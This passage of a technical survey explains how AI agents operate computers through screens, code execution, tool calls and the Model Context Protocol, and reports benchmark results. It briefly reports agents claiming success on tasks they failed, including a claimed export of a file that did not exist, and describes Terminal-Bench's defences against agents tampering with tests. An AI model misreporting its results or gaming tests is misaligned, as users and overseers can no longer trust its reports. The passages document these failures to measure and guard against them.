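Some tasks are too fast for this loop. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require ordinary reaction speed and mouse control. People succeed at over 95% of them, and models do far worse. Steelman Labs is a startup developing a separate, faster model for controlling the mouse, so it has an interest in the problem, and it wrote this before the release of GPT-6 Astra. But an agent that needs seconds to choose each action will struggle with a moving target, however accurate its clicks are.

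### What goes wrong when the clicks land

As grounding improved, other failures became more prominent. *Agent S* (2024) defines a grounding error as failing to interact correctly with a visible control despite correct reasoning, and a planning error as choosing an unsuitable plan. Early studies of desktop agents reported grounding errors as a main cause of failure. By April 2025, planning errors were the most common failures in *Agent S2*.

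*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture by dividing 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, which an agent has to complete in order. The team, at NVIDIA, had people label each step of recorded attempts. To score 14 models, they then used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

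The first four columns below show how often a step of each type made progress. The last three show the average number of steps an agent spent on a subgoal, by outcome.

| Model | Click | Drag or move | Keyboard | Scroll | Steps if completed | Steps if failed | Steps if impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 93.8% | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
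| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 84.1% | 8.7 | 18.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% | 44.9% | 93.0% | 91.1% | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.6% | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

MiniMax M3, an open model, still makes basic aiming mistakes. In one attempt to close a window, it clicked beside the button. The stronger models rarely make such mistakes, but all five in the table are weakest at dragging and moving the pointer.

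These percentages are less certain than they look. When a click makes no progress, the model may have missed its target, or it may have chosen the wrong menu and clicked it accurately. The judge was also much better at recognising completed subgoals than at recognising progress. It scored 74.7 for agreement with the progress labels, compared with 94.1 for an independent human reviewer. Large gaps, such as the one between MiniMax M3 and the others, are probably more meaningful than differences of a few points.

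Many of the remaining failures involve deciding when to stop. Some subgoals are impossible, for example because they call for a menu option that doesn't exist. Claude Opus 5 spent about 10 steps on such a subgoal before moving on, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 40. Agents can also waste effort on tasks they finish. In one attempt, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A test that inspects only the final files would count this attempt as a clean success.

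Models with similar overall scores can also fail in different ways. Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 74.8%, but Sol completed 93.1% of all feasible subgoals and Opus 5 only 85.6%. Roughly speaking, Sol missed about a quarter of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, while Opus 5 missed more than half.

Some models also had trouble with unfamiliar desktops. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 60.8% of tasks on less common versions of Linux with different desktops, compared with 82.1% of tasks that involved less common applications. MiniMax M3 completed 10.1% of the Linux tasks and 40.2% of the application tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both, with 78.5% and 76.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that training environments contain few such desktops, because developers gain little commercially from supporting them.

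## Writing and running code, with the results fed back

A click or keystroke usually has one small effect. A model can instead act by writing a program, which the harness runs. The program may be a single shell command or a hundred-line Python script, and its output and exit status become the model's next observation.

Suppose a user wants the total of the amounts in `orders.csv`, a file with three orders. The model writes:

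```python
import csv
rows = list(csv.DictReader(open("orders.csv")))
amounts = [float(r["amount"]) for r in rows]
print(sum(amounts))
```

The harness runs the script and returns exit status 1 with this message:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "total.py", line 3, in <module>
    amounts = [float(r["amount"]) for r in rows]
ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,250.00'
```

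The message identifies both the line that failed and the value that caused the failure. Python's `float` doesn't accept a comma, so the model changes line 3 to remove commas first:

```python
amounts = [float(r["amount"].replace(",", "")) for r in rows]
```

The second run prints `1349.5` and exits with status 0, which shows only that nothing crashed. To check the result, the model prints each original entry next to the number the script made of it:

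```
80.00     ->  80.0
1,250.00  ->  1250.0
19.50     ->  19.5
```

All three are right, so the model can report the total.

### Fresh processes and persistent sessions

How much the model has to resend after an error depends on the harness. If the harness starts a new process for every action, `rows` disappears when the process ends, and the model must send the whole script again. Files survive, and environment variables (small named settings) can too. *Quine* (2026), a design in which agents run as ordinary operating-system processes, uses environment variables to pass progress markers from one process to the next.

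Alternatively, the harness can keep one Python session open, as a Jupyter notebook does. `rows` then still exists after the failed attempt, so the model sends only the corrected line and the `print`. The harness in *I-PTC* (2026) runs code one statement at a time, so an error in the third statement leaves the results of the first two in place.

A persistent session can save an agent a lot of work. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), agents that analysed data in a fresh session each time produced 1,213 errors, mostly because they used variables that no longer existed or defined the same quantity in conflicting ways. Agents with a persistent session produced 91. Fresh sessions also made the context 3.9 times as long on average, because the agents kept reloading data and repeating earlier explanations.

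May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*. Their agent inspects items to learn their values and weights, then tries to pick the most valuable set within a weight limit. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on demonstrations from persistent sessions and tested it on 25 problems. With a persistent session, the model reached 77% of the best possible value. When the harness wiped the variables after every action, the model reached 61% and used 4.4 times as many tokens, because it kept rebuilding its table of items.

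The gap grew much larger, to 66% versus 7%, when each action could make at most 25 tool calls. Building the table took about 50 calls, so the limit interrupted the agent halfway. The reset then erased the partial table, and the agent had to start again. Repeats made up 96% of its inspections.

An agent trained to work without a persistent session did worse when given one. May and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on demonstrations with resets. It scored 51% with resets and 23% in a persistent session, both at the looser limit of 80 calls. These results are for one small model on one puzzle, but they suggest that developers should retest an agent after changing this setting.

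Open sessions can also make it hard to track which variables are current, a common problem for people who use notebooks. *I-PTC* argues that this matters less for agents because their context keeps the full history of code and output in order. That argument is weaker for long runs, when the harness replaces the history with a summary that may omit a variable's value.

An open terminal also gives the harness no clear signal that a command has finished, whereas a separate process ends. The harness has to recognise the prompt for the next command or wait until the output stops. In *Linglong Agent Service*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) timed scripted commands and found that a step took about 50 milliseconds in an open terminal, against about 4 milliseconds for a separate call. Changing only how the harness detected the end of a command changed the time by a factor of 4 to 20. Still, a model may need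 seconds to write its next action, so 50 milliseconds hardly matters in most runs.

### What fits into one action

If the user had 300 order files, the model could put the same few lines inside a loop and add a condition that skips cancelled orders, making one decision instead of 300. The harness returns only what the program prints, so the contents of the files would never enter the model's context. A script can also move the mouse or call other tools in bulk this way.

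Code also lets the model make its own tools. It can turn the comma fix into a function called `read_amount`, save it to a file and use it in later scripts. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) applies this to a robot arm. The basic interface can only preview, check and carry out movements and gripper commands, so the model writes its own functions for choosing a grasp or measuring a container. In one version of the experiment, the model can store these functions for later attempts.

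The drawback of running code is that more happens before the model receives any feedback. A wrong line inside a loop can misname 300 files before the harness returns any output, whereas a wrong click usually affects one control.

### Code compared with JSON and text

In early 2024, most agents called a tool by writing its name and arguments in either a fixed text format or JSON, a notation for structured data. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic comparison of these formats with Python code. The researchers called the code version CodeAct and tested 17 existing models.

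In the first experiment, each answer was a single tool call, so code's loops and variables couldn't help. Code was the best format for 8 of the 17 models. GPT-4 Turbo did better with JSON, getting 82.7% of calls right against 76.7% with code. According to the paper, this may be because the developers of closed models trained them specifically on JSON.

The second experiment used 82 new tasks in areas such as travel planning, finance and web browsing, most of which required several calls to several tools. The models had no worked examples and at most ten turns, and the final answer had to match the correct one exactly. These are the success rates for five of the models:

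| Model | Code | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% | 56.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. GPT-4 Turbo also needed fewer turns with code, averaging 5.5 against 7.6 with JSON and 7.7 with text. The CodeAct team wrote the tasks and chose a kind that suits code. But GPT-4 Turbo did worse with code on single calls and more than 20 points better when it had to combine calls, so code's advantage probably came from loops and variables rather than familiarity with Python.

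Later work has mostly kept the idea and extended the session. *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared code in a persistent Python session with JSON tool calls on six newer models and two tests. Code did better in 11 of 12 settings, by up to 13.5 percentage points, and the system cut total token use by 28.4%. The harness can also place a live object, such as a table already in memory, directly into the session and take the finished object out, whereas with CodeAct, data had to go in through files and come out as printed text. Ran and colleagues were testing their own system, but their result agrees in direction with the earlier study. The Python tool for GPT-6 Astra, whose session stays open between calls, follows the same general design.

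### Commands designed for a model

A shell gives a model commands that were designed for human programmers. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would do better with a set of commands designed for models, called an agent-computer interface. The tests used SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. For each one, the model has to change the project's code so that the tests for that problem pass.

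SWE-agent keeps the shell and adds a few commands:

- `open` shows 100 lines of a file, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below.
- `edit 404:407` replaces those four lines and immediately shows the new version. A linter, a program that finds errors in code without running it, checks each edit. If it finds a serious error, the harness discards the edit and shows the model what was wrong.
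- The search commands return at most 50 results. If there are more, the harness returns none and suggests a narrower search.

The harness also shortens all but the last five observations to a single line each.

On a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with this interface and 11.0% with only a shell. The paper's introduction gives a larger gap of 10.7 points, which matches the score of a shell agent that had no worked example to follow (7.3%). Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time:

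| Change to the interface | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (full SWE-agent) | 18.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Editing without the linter | 15.0% |
| Full history instead of the last five observations | 15.0% |
| 30 lines of a file at a time | 14.3% |
| Whole file at once | 12.7% |
| Search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |

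The oddest result is that showing search matches one at a time, as many editors do, worked worse than giving the model no special search commands. The model stepped through every match and used up its budget or its context. One percentage point here is three problems, so the drops of two or three points could be chance. The drops of six or more are less likely to be.

Even with the linter, GPT-4 Turbo had difficulty editing. On the full test, 51.7% of its attempts included at least one failed edit. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

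Many coding agents followed. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of their source code, found that agents built for benchmarks, including SWE-agent and its successor mini-SWE-agent, treat every task as new. Five command-line agents for everyday use, among them Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, can remember information such as a project's conventions from one session to the next. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats interfaces like SWE-agent's as a transitional fix and argues that developers should redesign software so that machines can operate it directly.

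The percentages in the table come from a 2023 model, and stronger models may well need less help. It is still normal to report a coding score for a model and harness together, because changing either can change the score.

### Terminal-Bench

The main current test of this kind of work is *Terminal-Bench*, which Merrill, Shaw and colleagues built around the command line. Each task has an instruction, a human-verified solution, a set of tests, and a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The first version, released in May 2025, had 80 tasks in areas such as configuring networks, analysing data and fixing security vulnerabilities.

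Terminal-Bench 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 harder tasks and allows eight hours for each. The agent must produce something the tests can inspect, which the Terminal-Bench team says may be a database snapshot, a trained model, a chip design, a formal proof or a musical score. When the attempt ends, the harness copies these files into a second container and runs the tests there, which makes it much harder for an agent to pass by tampering with the tests. When reviewing a new task, the team also runs an agent that tries to cheat.

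The agents have internet access and an instruction not to look for solutions to the task. The team calls this instruction "surprisingly effective".

In September 2026 OpenAI reported 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, 52.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A later leaderboard, in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, includes models released up to the end of that month:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Tasks solved | Tokens, full run | Cost, full run |
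|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 64.8% | 8.0 billion | $4,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 61.8% | 19.4 billion | $7,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 37.3% | 4.4 billion | $2,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 12.4% | 21.6 billion | $9,600 |

The margins of error are about three points either way, so the order at the top is uncertain, but scores are clearly rising quickly. Claude Sonnet went from 12.4% to 61.8% in three months, and GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra's score for less than a fifth of the cost. Scores also rose quickly on Terminal-Bench-Science, a related set of 70 research workflows. The best model solved 30.0% of them when the benchmark was released, and OpenAI later reported 64.6% for Astra.

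Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench aren't comparable, because the team keeps replacing easy tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 83.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 and 33.8% of those in version 3.0. For version 4.0, the team dropped two tasks that every current model family solved in all five attempts.

### When the code runs and the answer is wrong

Suppose a fourth order arrives from a German customer, with the amount written as `1.250,00`. The corrected script removes the comma, leaving `1.25000`, which Python reads as 1.25. The script exits with status 0, but the total is 1,248.75 too low. The earlier repair worked because Python rejected the bad value, but it accepts this one, so only a check like the printed comparison would reveal the mistake.

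Errors of this general kind were already the most common in SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 248 failed attempts into categories, after finding that it agreed with their own labels 87% of the time. In 52.0% of the failures, the agent's fix didn't solve the problem or was too narrow. Repeated failed edits, which the linter at least makes visible, accounted for 23.4%.

Only good tests catch such mistakes, and even experts write faulty ones. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, some relied on outside resources that had since changed, some didn't allow enough time or computing power for a valid solution, and others had instructions that didn't match the tests. After the repairs, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code improved by 12.1%, so the benchmark had caused some of the agent's apparent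 failures. Version 4.0 included another 19 fixes.

A test can also be too lenient. Terminal-Bench's tests check only the final state, not the commands that led to it, so an agent can pass after doing something reckless. In everyday use, the agent often writes the tests itself and tends to build its own misunderstandings into them. An agent that assumes every comma separates thousands will probably test its script on numbers like `1,250.00` and miss the error on numbers like `1.250,00`, where the comma marks the decimal.

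New commands can't access some information. For example, when a programmer pauses a running program in a debugger, the values of its variables exist only in that program's memory, and a second process can't simply read them. In Zhang and Jiang's tests, completing such tasks step by step required a terminal that stayed open between commands. If the whole sequence of debugger commands was known in advance, a single script could complete the task in 29 milliseconds instead of 573. But finding a bug usually requires seeing the result of each command before choosing the next.

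Through a terminal, an agent can still operate only programs that accept typed commands. For other programs, Zhang and Jiang offer a component that a developer builds in beforehand. When the program hits an error, the component sends the details to the agent and runs the agent's inspection requests inside the program. They haven't yet measured whether this leads to correct repairs. If a desktop program doesn't accept typed commands, lacks such a component and hasn't saved its data to a file, the agent has to go back to looking at the screen.

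## Calling APIs and other predefined tools

Many programs that people use through a window or a web page also have an API. In OpenAI's parcel exercise, the agent needed a click and two screenshots to learn that order 1042 was in locker 18. If the shop offers its order records through an API, a developer can turn the lookup into a tool. The agent can then get the locker number with one request and no screenshots.

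### One tool call from start to finish

The developer first describes the tool in a schema, a machine-readable statement of what the tool accepts:

```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one order by its number.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "order_number": { "type": "integer" } },
    "required": ["order_number"],
    "additionalProperties": false
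  }
}
```

The tool takes exactly one argument, a whole number. The steps below follow OpenAI's *Function calling*, with a separate step for validation.

1. The harness sends the model this definition and the user's question, "Where is order 1042?"
2. The model replies with a structured request: `{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_number": 1042}}`.
3. The harness checks the request against the schema. It would reject `"#1042"`, which is text.
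4. The harness calls the shop's API. It can use a stored password or key that the model never sees.
5. The API returns `{"status": "ready", "locker": 18}`. The harness adds this to the context and sends everything back to the model, which answers the user or makes another call.

Some systems prevent malformed requests before the third step. OpenAI's "strict" setting makes the model's arguments fit the schema, as long as the schema uses only supported features. But a schema describes only the form of a request. If the model swaps two digits and asks for order 1024, the request still fits the schema, and the agent may report another customer's locker. The shop's server therefore still has to check whether the user is allowed to see that order.

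### The Model Context Protocol

Suppose five AI applications each need to work with 40 services. If every application has its own format for tools, developers must write 5 × 40 = 200 connectors. With a shared format, each application and each service needs only one implementation, for a total of 45. For $M$ applications and $N$ services, the number of implementations falls from $M \times N$ to $M + N$. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to provide such a format, and other major AI companies have since adopted it.

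The AI application, or host, runs one client for each server it connects to. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run anywhere. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host is the code editor Visual Studio Code. To use Sentry, a service for tracking software errors, the editor creates a client that connects to a server on Sentry's platform. To read local files, it creates another client, which connects to a server on the user's machine. The model writes a tool call and the host passes it to the right client, so the model never contacts either server directly.

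To find out what a server offers, the client sends a `tools/list` request and receives names, descriptions and schemas like the one above. The list may depend on the user's permissions, so the shop could show a refund tool only to staff who may issue refunds. To use a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "get_order", "arguments": { "order_number": 1042 } }
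}
```

A real request also includes the protocol version and some details about the client. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. If the tool exists but can't do what the model asked, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, with an explanation. In the specification's example, the server rejects a departure date in the past and includes today's date in the message, so the model can choose a valid one. Clients must not rely on a server's statements about how its tools behave unless they trust the server, because a hostile server could lie.

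The current version of the Model Context Protocol is named for its release date, 2026-07-28. According to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main change is that client and server no longer open a session before exchanging requests. Each request now contains everything the server needs to interpret it, so a company can run many copies of its server and any copy can answer.

If a server has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it now returns an identifier like `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes in every later call. The model can then use the same basket with different tools, as long as the identifier stays in its context.

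A server can also pause a call to ask the user something. The database company Supabase plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project before its server creates one.

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the technical direction. Under MCP's governance rules, two lead maintainers can veto any decision by the other maintainers. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat.

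Monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits have risen from about 97 million in December 2025 to almost half a billion. Such figures usually include automated installations, so they are a poor measure of the number of users. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

### When the tools fill the context

MCP makes it easy to connect an agent to dozens of servers, but many harnesses put every tool definition into the context before the model reads the user's request. With thousands of tools, the definitions alone can take up hundreds of thousands of tokens.

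Tool results also take up space in the context. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November 2025, gives the example of a user who wants a meeting transcript from Google Drive attached to a customer record in Salesforce. The transcript enters the context as the result of one call, and the model then has to write it out again as an argument of the next. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens. The model may also make mistakes while copying the transcript.

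Tool search reduces the number of tool definitions the model has to read. The harness holds most of them back and gives the model a search tool. If the model searches for "salesforce", the harness loads only the matching definitions. OpenAI's *Tool search* explains that the harness adds them at the end of the context, which preserves the discount for repeated input. GitHub's *Tool search* says that the company's command-line coding agent switches to this method automatically when a user has connected enough tools. Users can exempt a server whose tools they need constantly.

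OpenAI measured the effect on 250 tasks from the MCP Atlas benchmark, with all 36 of its servers connected. Token use fell by 47% with no loss of accuracy, according to *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026).

Anthropic's post proposes going further and letting the model call the tools from code. The harness presents each server as a folder and each tool as a file. The model looks through the folders, reads the few files it needs and writes a program, which for the transcript might look like this:

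```python
transcript = google_drive.get_document("meeting-notes")
salesforce.update_record("lead-7", notes=transcript)
print("Attached", len(transcript), "characters")
```

As with any script, only the printed line enters the model's context, and the transcript goes directly from one service to the other. The harness can also replace names and email addresses with placeholders before data reaches the model, then restore the real values when a program passes them to another service.

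According to the post, this approach cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, "a time and cost saving of 98.7%". The figure is an illustration, and Anthropic describes no experiment behind it and gives no set of tasks, model or success rate. The percentage is correct for tokens, but the saving in money would probably be smaller, because tool definitions repeat at every step and would often qualify for the same discount. Measured savings have been smaller, such as OpenAI's 47% and CaveAgent's still lower saving over JSON tool calls. Neither test reproduced Anthropic's scenario, so a very large collection of tools could still produce a bigger saving.

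Running the model's code also requires more sandboxing, monitoring and limits on computing resources than a plain tool call does. Some programmers skip MCP altogether. In *Code execution with MCP*, a note on Anthropic's post, Willison (2025) prefers command-line programs and code libraries for work with coding agents. A capable model can already use many of these and can read a command's help text when needed.

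### Skills and generated commands

A skill is a folder of reusable scripts, instructions and other material for one kind of task. The instructions go in a file named `SKILL.md`. A skill for the transcript task might contain the program above and a note on which Salesforce field to use, so the agent doesn't have to work this out again.

CLI-Anything, an open-source project, uses a coding agent to write commands for desktop programs that have few or none. The agent reads the program's source code and writes a command-line wrapper, a set of text commands that run the program's existing functions. An image editor might get commands such as `crop` and `resize`. This is much cheaper than having programmers write each wrapper by hand, but it works best when the source code is available.

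An agent with only predefined tools can perform only the operations that someone has exposed. With just `get_order`, it can look up 300 orders in a loop but can't cancel any of them. If the wrapper for the image editor leaves out a filter, the agent can't apply it, although a person could find it in a menu. Skills and tool search make existing operations easier to find and combine but don't add new ones, and an agent that lacks a skill may fail at a task it could have done on the screen. Generated wrappers add operations, but only those that the coding agent included. This limit can also make the agent safer, since an agent that can only look up orders can't delete them by mistake.

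### AutomationBench

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests how well agents do office work through APIs alone. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, built the benchmark from patterns in its customers' workflows. It simulates 47 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, with about 500 API operations in total. The agent has one tool that searches the API descriptions and returns the five best matches, and another that sends a request to any address in the simulation. It gets one instruction and up to 50 steps, and it can't ask questions.

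Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which an agent has to mark a newly closed deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. Three customers have names beginning with "Meridian". The deal is worth €120,000, and the spreadsheet contains an old exchange rate of 1.10 and a newer one of 1.30. The newer rate gives the correct value of $156,000. Another sheet lists the customer as "Mid-Market" in an old row and "Enterprise" in a newer one. The rule about whom to notify is in an email that the instruction doesn't mention. The rule also requires a second notice if the customer has an urgent support case, and the only such case is filed under the parent company.

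A program then grades the task from the final state of the applications, regardless of what the agent reports. It checks that the agent updated the right deal and sent both notices with the correct details. Three more checks confirm that no notice went to the wrong teams, so the agent can't pass by emailing everyone. If any check fails, the whole task fails.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, at 9.9%. Shepard and Salimans also gave two models easier sets of tools:

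| Tools available | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then raw API requests | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Zapier's simplified tools | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Only the simplified tools the task needs | 14.3% | 3.8% |

Gemini still failed about 86% of the tasks when it had exactly the tools it needed, so finding the right tool was only part of the difficulty. When Shepard and Salimans instead gave hints about which API operations to call and where to find the values, even small models such as Haiku scored around 80–100%. Haiku also scored 97% on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions. The models could evidently make the calls, and their main difficulty was working out which records and rules mattered.

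The agents often didn't notice their mistakes. Opus reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Typical errors were giving up after one search, handling only some of the emails in a list, and paraphrasing text that the instruction required word for word.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In September, OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude figure includes results from Opus 5, which was used on about 40% of the tasks after Fable's safety filter blocked a step. By early December, the best scores by field ranged from 43.3% in human resources, by GPT-6.2 Astra, to 68.0% in marketing and operations, where Google's Gemini 4 Neon led or tied for first.

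The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the same private tasks but gives partial credit. Its main score is the share of a task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking a guardrail, such as the rule against notifying the wrong team. The firm's *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported a top score of 48.6% in July, and every model in that first round broke some guardrails. By late November, its *AutomationBench-AA* listed Gemini 4 Neon at 79.3%.

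The two sets of scores differ so much because each task has many checks. The 657 private tasks have nearly 12,000 checks, or about 18 each. An agent that had a 97% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, would pass all 18 in $0.97^{18} \approx 58\%$ of tasks. Partial credit shows how close an agent came, but a business that has to find and repair the one wrong record may care more about the strict score.

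Early scores on AutomationBench were low partly because of how it was designed. Language models helped write the tasks, and Zapier made the tasks harder with tricks it had found to work against the models of the time. The simulated services also require no login, and the checks look for exact text. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent would succeed in a particular company.

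## The same tasks done through screens and through commands

An agent can often do the same job either by clicking through a program's windows or by sending commands. Most published scores can't show which works better, because tests of screen agents and command agents differ in their tasks, starting states, checks and rules.

Even the format of the commands can matter. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave models the same operations either as MCP tools or as typed commands. In the household game ALFWorld, the small open model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1% with tools and 56.7% with commands. In the WebShop shopping test, it did better with tools, scoring 64.4% against 59.5%. A comparison that changes the format, the available operations and the model together can't show which of them caused a difference in scores.

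### 440 tasks done both ways

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) is the most closely matched comparison so far for desktop programs. It tested screen agents and command agents on the same 440 tasks in 18 applications, with the same goals, starting states and verifiers. Most of the tasks came from *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a collection of desktop tasks with programs that check the result. The researchers removed tasks that suited only one kind of agent and rewrote the instructions to describe only the outcome, since the originals often explained which menus to use.

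The screen agents received screenshots and could use only the mouse and keyboard. The command agents had to make every change through commands from CLI-Anything. They could use the shell to look around and check results, but not to edit files directly. A task counted as passed only if it passed every check.

The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, while the best command agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 48.2%. The last column below comes from a later experiment in which the researchers repaired the commands. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

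| Kind of work | Tasks | Screen | Original commands | Repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 51 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Audio | 49 | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 49 | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| CAD and 3D | 49 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 39 | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Video and streaming | 38 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
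| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Presentations | 32 | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Communication | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Game development | 19 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Web | 17 | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| **All tasks** | **440** | **59.1%** | **48.2%** | **69.3%** |
| Average time per task | | 456 s | 188 s | 163 s |

Commands did better at visual design. Many of these tasks involved diagrams, which a program stores as a list of shapes, labels and connections. In one task, the agent had to draw a four-page diagram of a software system. Every command agent succeeded, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. But when the task was to add four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity, every screen agent succeeded by using the menus, and every command agent failed because the commands couldn't reliably create labels.

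The two best agents used different models and harnesses, so the 11-point gap isn't purely a difference between interfaces. The gap was larger for the three models that ran on both interfaces. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of tasks with the screen and 24.3% with commands, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% and 24.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 49.1% and 25.2%. But switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 doubled the command score, and nobody ran GPT-5.5 on the screen. The speed advantage also depends on the model. Sonnet took 209 seconds per task with commands and 245 with the screen, a much smaller difference than between the two best agents.

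### Missing commands

To find out how much the available commands limited the agents, Zhou and colleagues examined every check the verifiers could make. The original commands could reliably produce the required result for only 37.6% of these checks. The command agent still passed 48.2% of the tasks, presumably because the tasks use some checks much more often than others.

The researchers then had Codex repair or add commands until every check could be met, which raised the success rate to 69.3%. Scores fell by three tasks for documents and two for spreadsheets, but drops this small may be due to chance.

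Comparing the 69.3% with the screen agent's 59.1% is unfair because Codex could read the verifiers while it wrote the missing commands, so it built exactly the operations that the tests required. Someone writing commands for a new program wouldn't have that information. The experiment shows that missing commands caused much of the original shortfall, but they weren't the only problem, since the agent still failed 30.7% of the tasks with all the necessary operations available.

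### What went wrong on each side

Zhou and colleagues also examined 80 failed attempts by each of the two best agents and assigned each failure one main cause. Of the failures using commands, 93.8% came from commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. For example, an agent had to relabel four objects in the 3D design program FreeCAD. The command tool expected its own file format and crashed on FreeCAD's, so the agent declared the task infeasible.

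The remaining command failures involved defaults that a program normally fills in. In another FreeCAD task, the agent had to add a sphere and label it "Planet". FreeCAD gives each object an internal name as well as a label, and adding a sphere through the menu automatically sets the internal name to "Sphere". The command agent used "Planet" for both. The verifier looked for an object named "Sphere", found none and marked the task as failed. The instruction hadn't mentioned the internal name, so the check favoured using the menu, which set the expected name by default.

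When agents worked through screens, 61.3% of the failures came from carrying out a procedure incorrectly, such as doing steps in the wrong order or stopping too early. The other 38.7% came from not finding the right menu or setting. One agent correctly added three labels to a recording, went through a dialog to export them, and reported that it was done, but the exported file didn't exist.

The researchers rewrote 176 tasks with step-by-step instructions, including menu paths and the order of actions. GPT-5.4 finished about a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one extra task. Most of its failures must therefore have had causes other than not knowing the menus, such as losing track of a long sequence.

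### When the agent may write its own code

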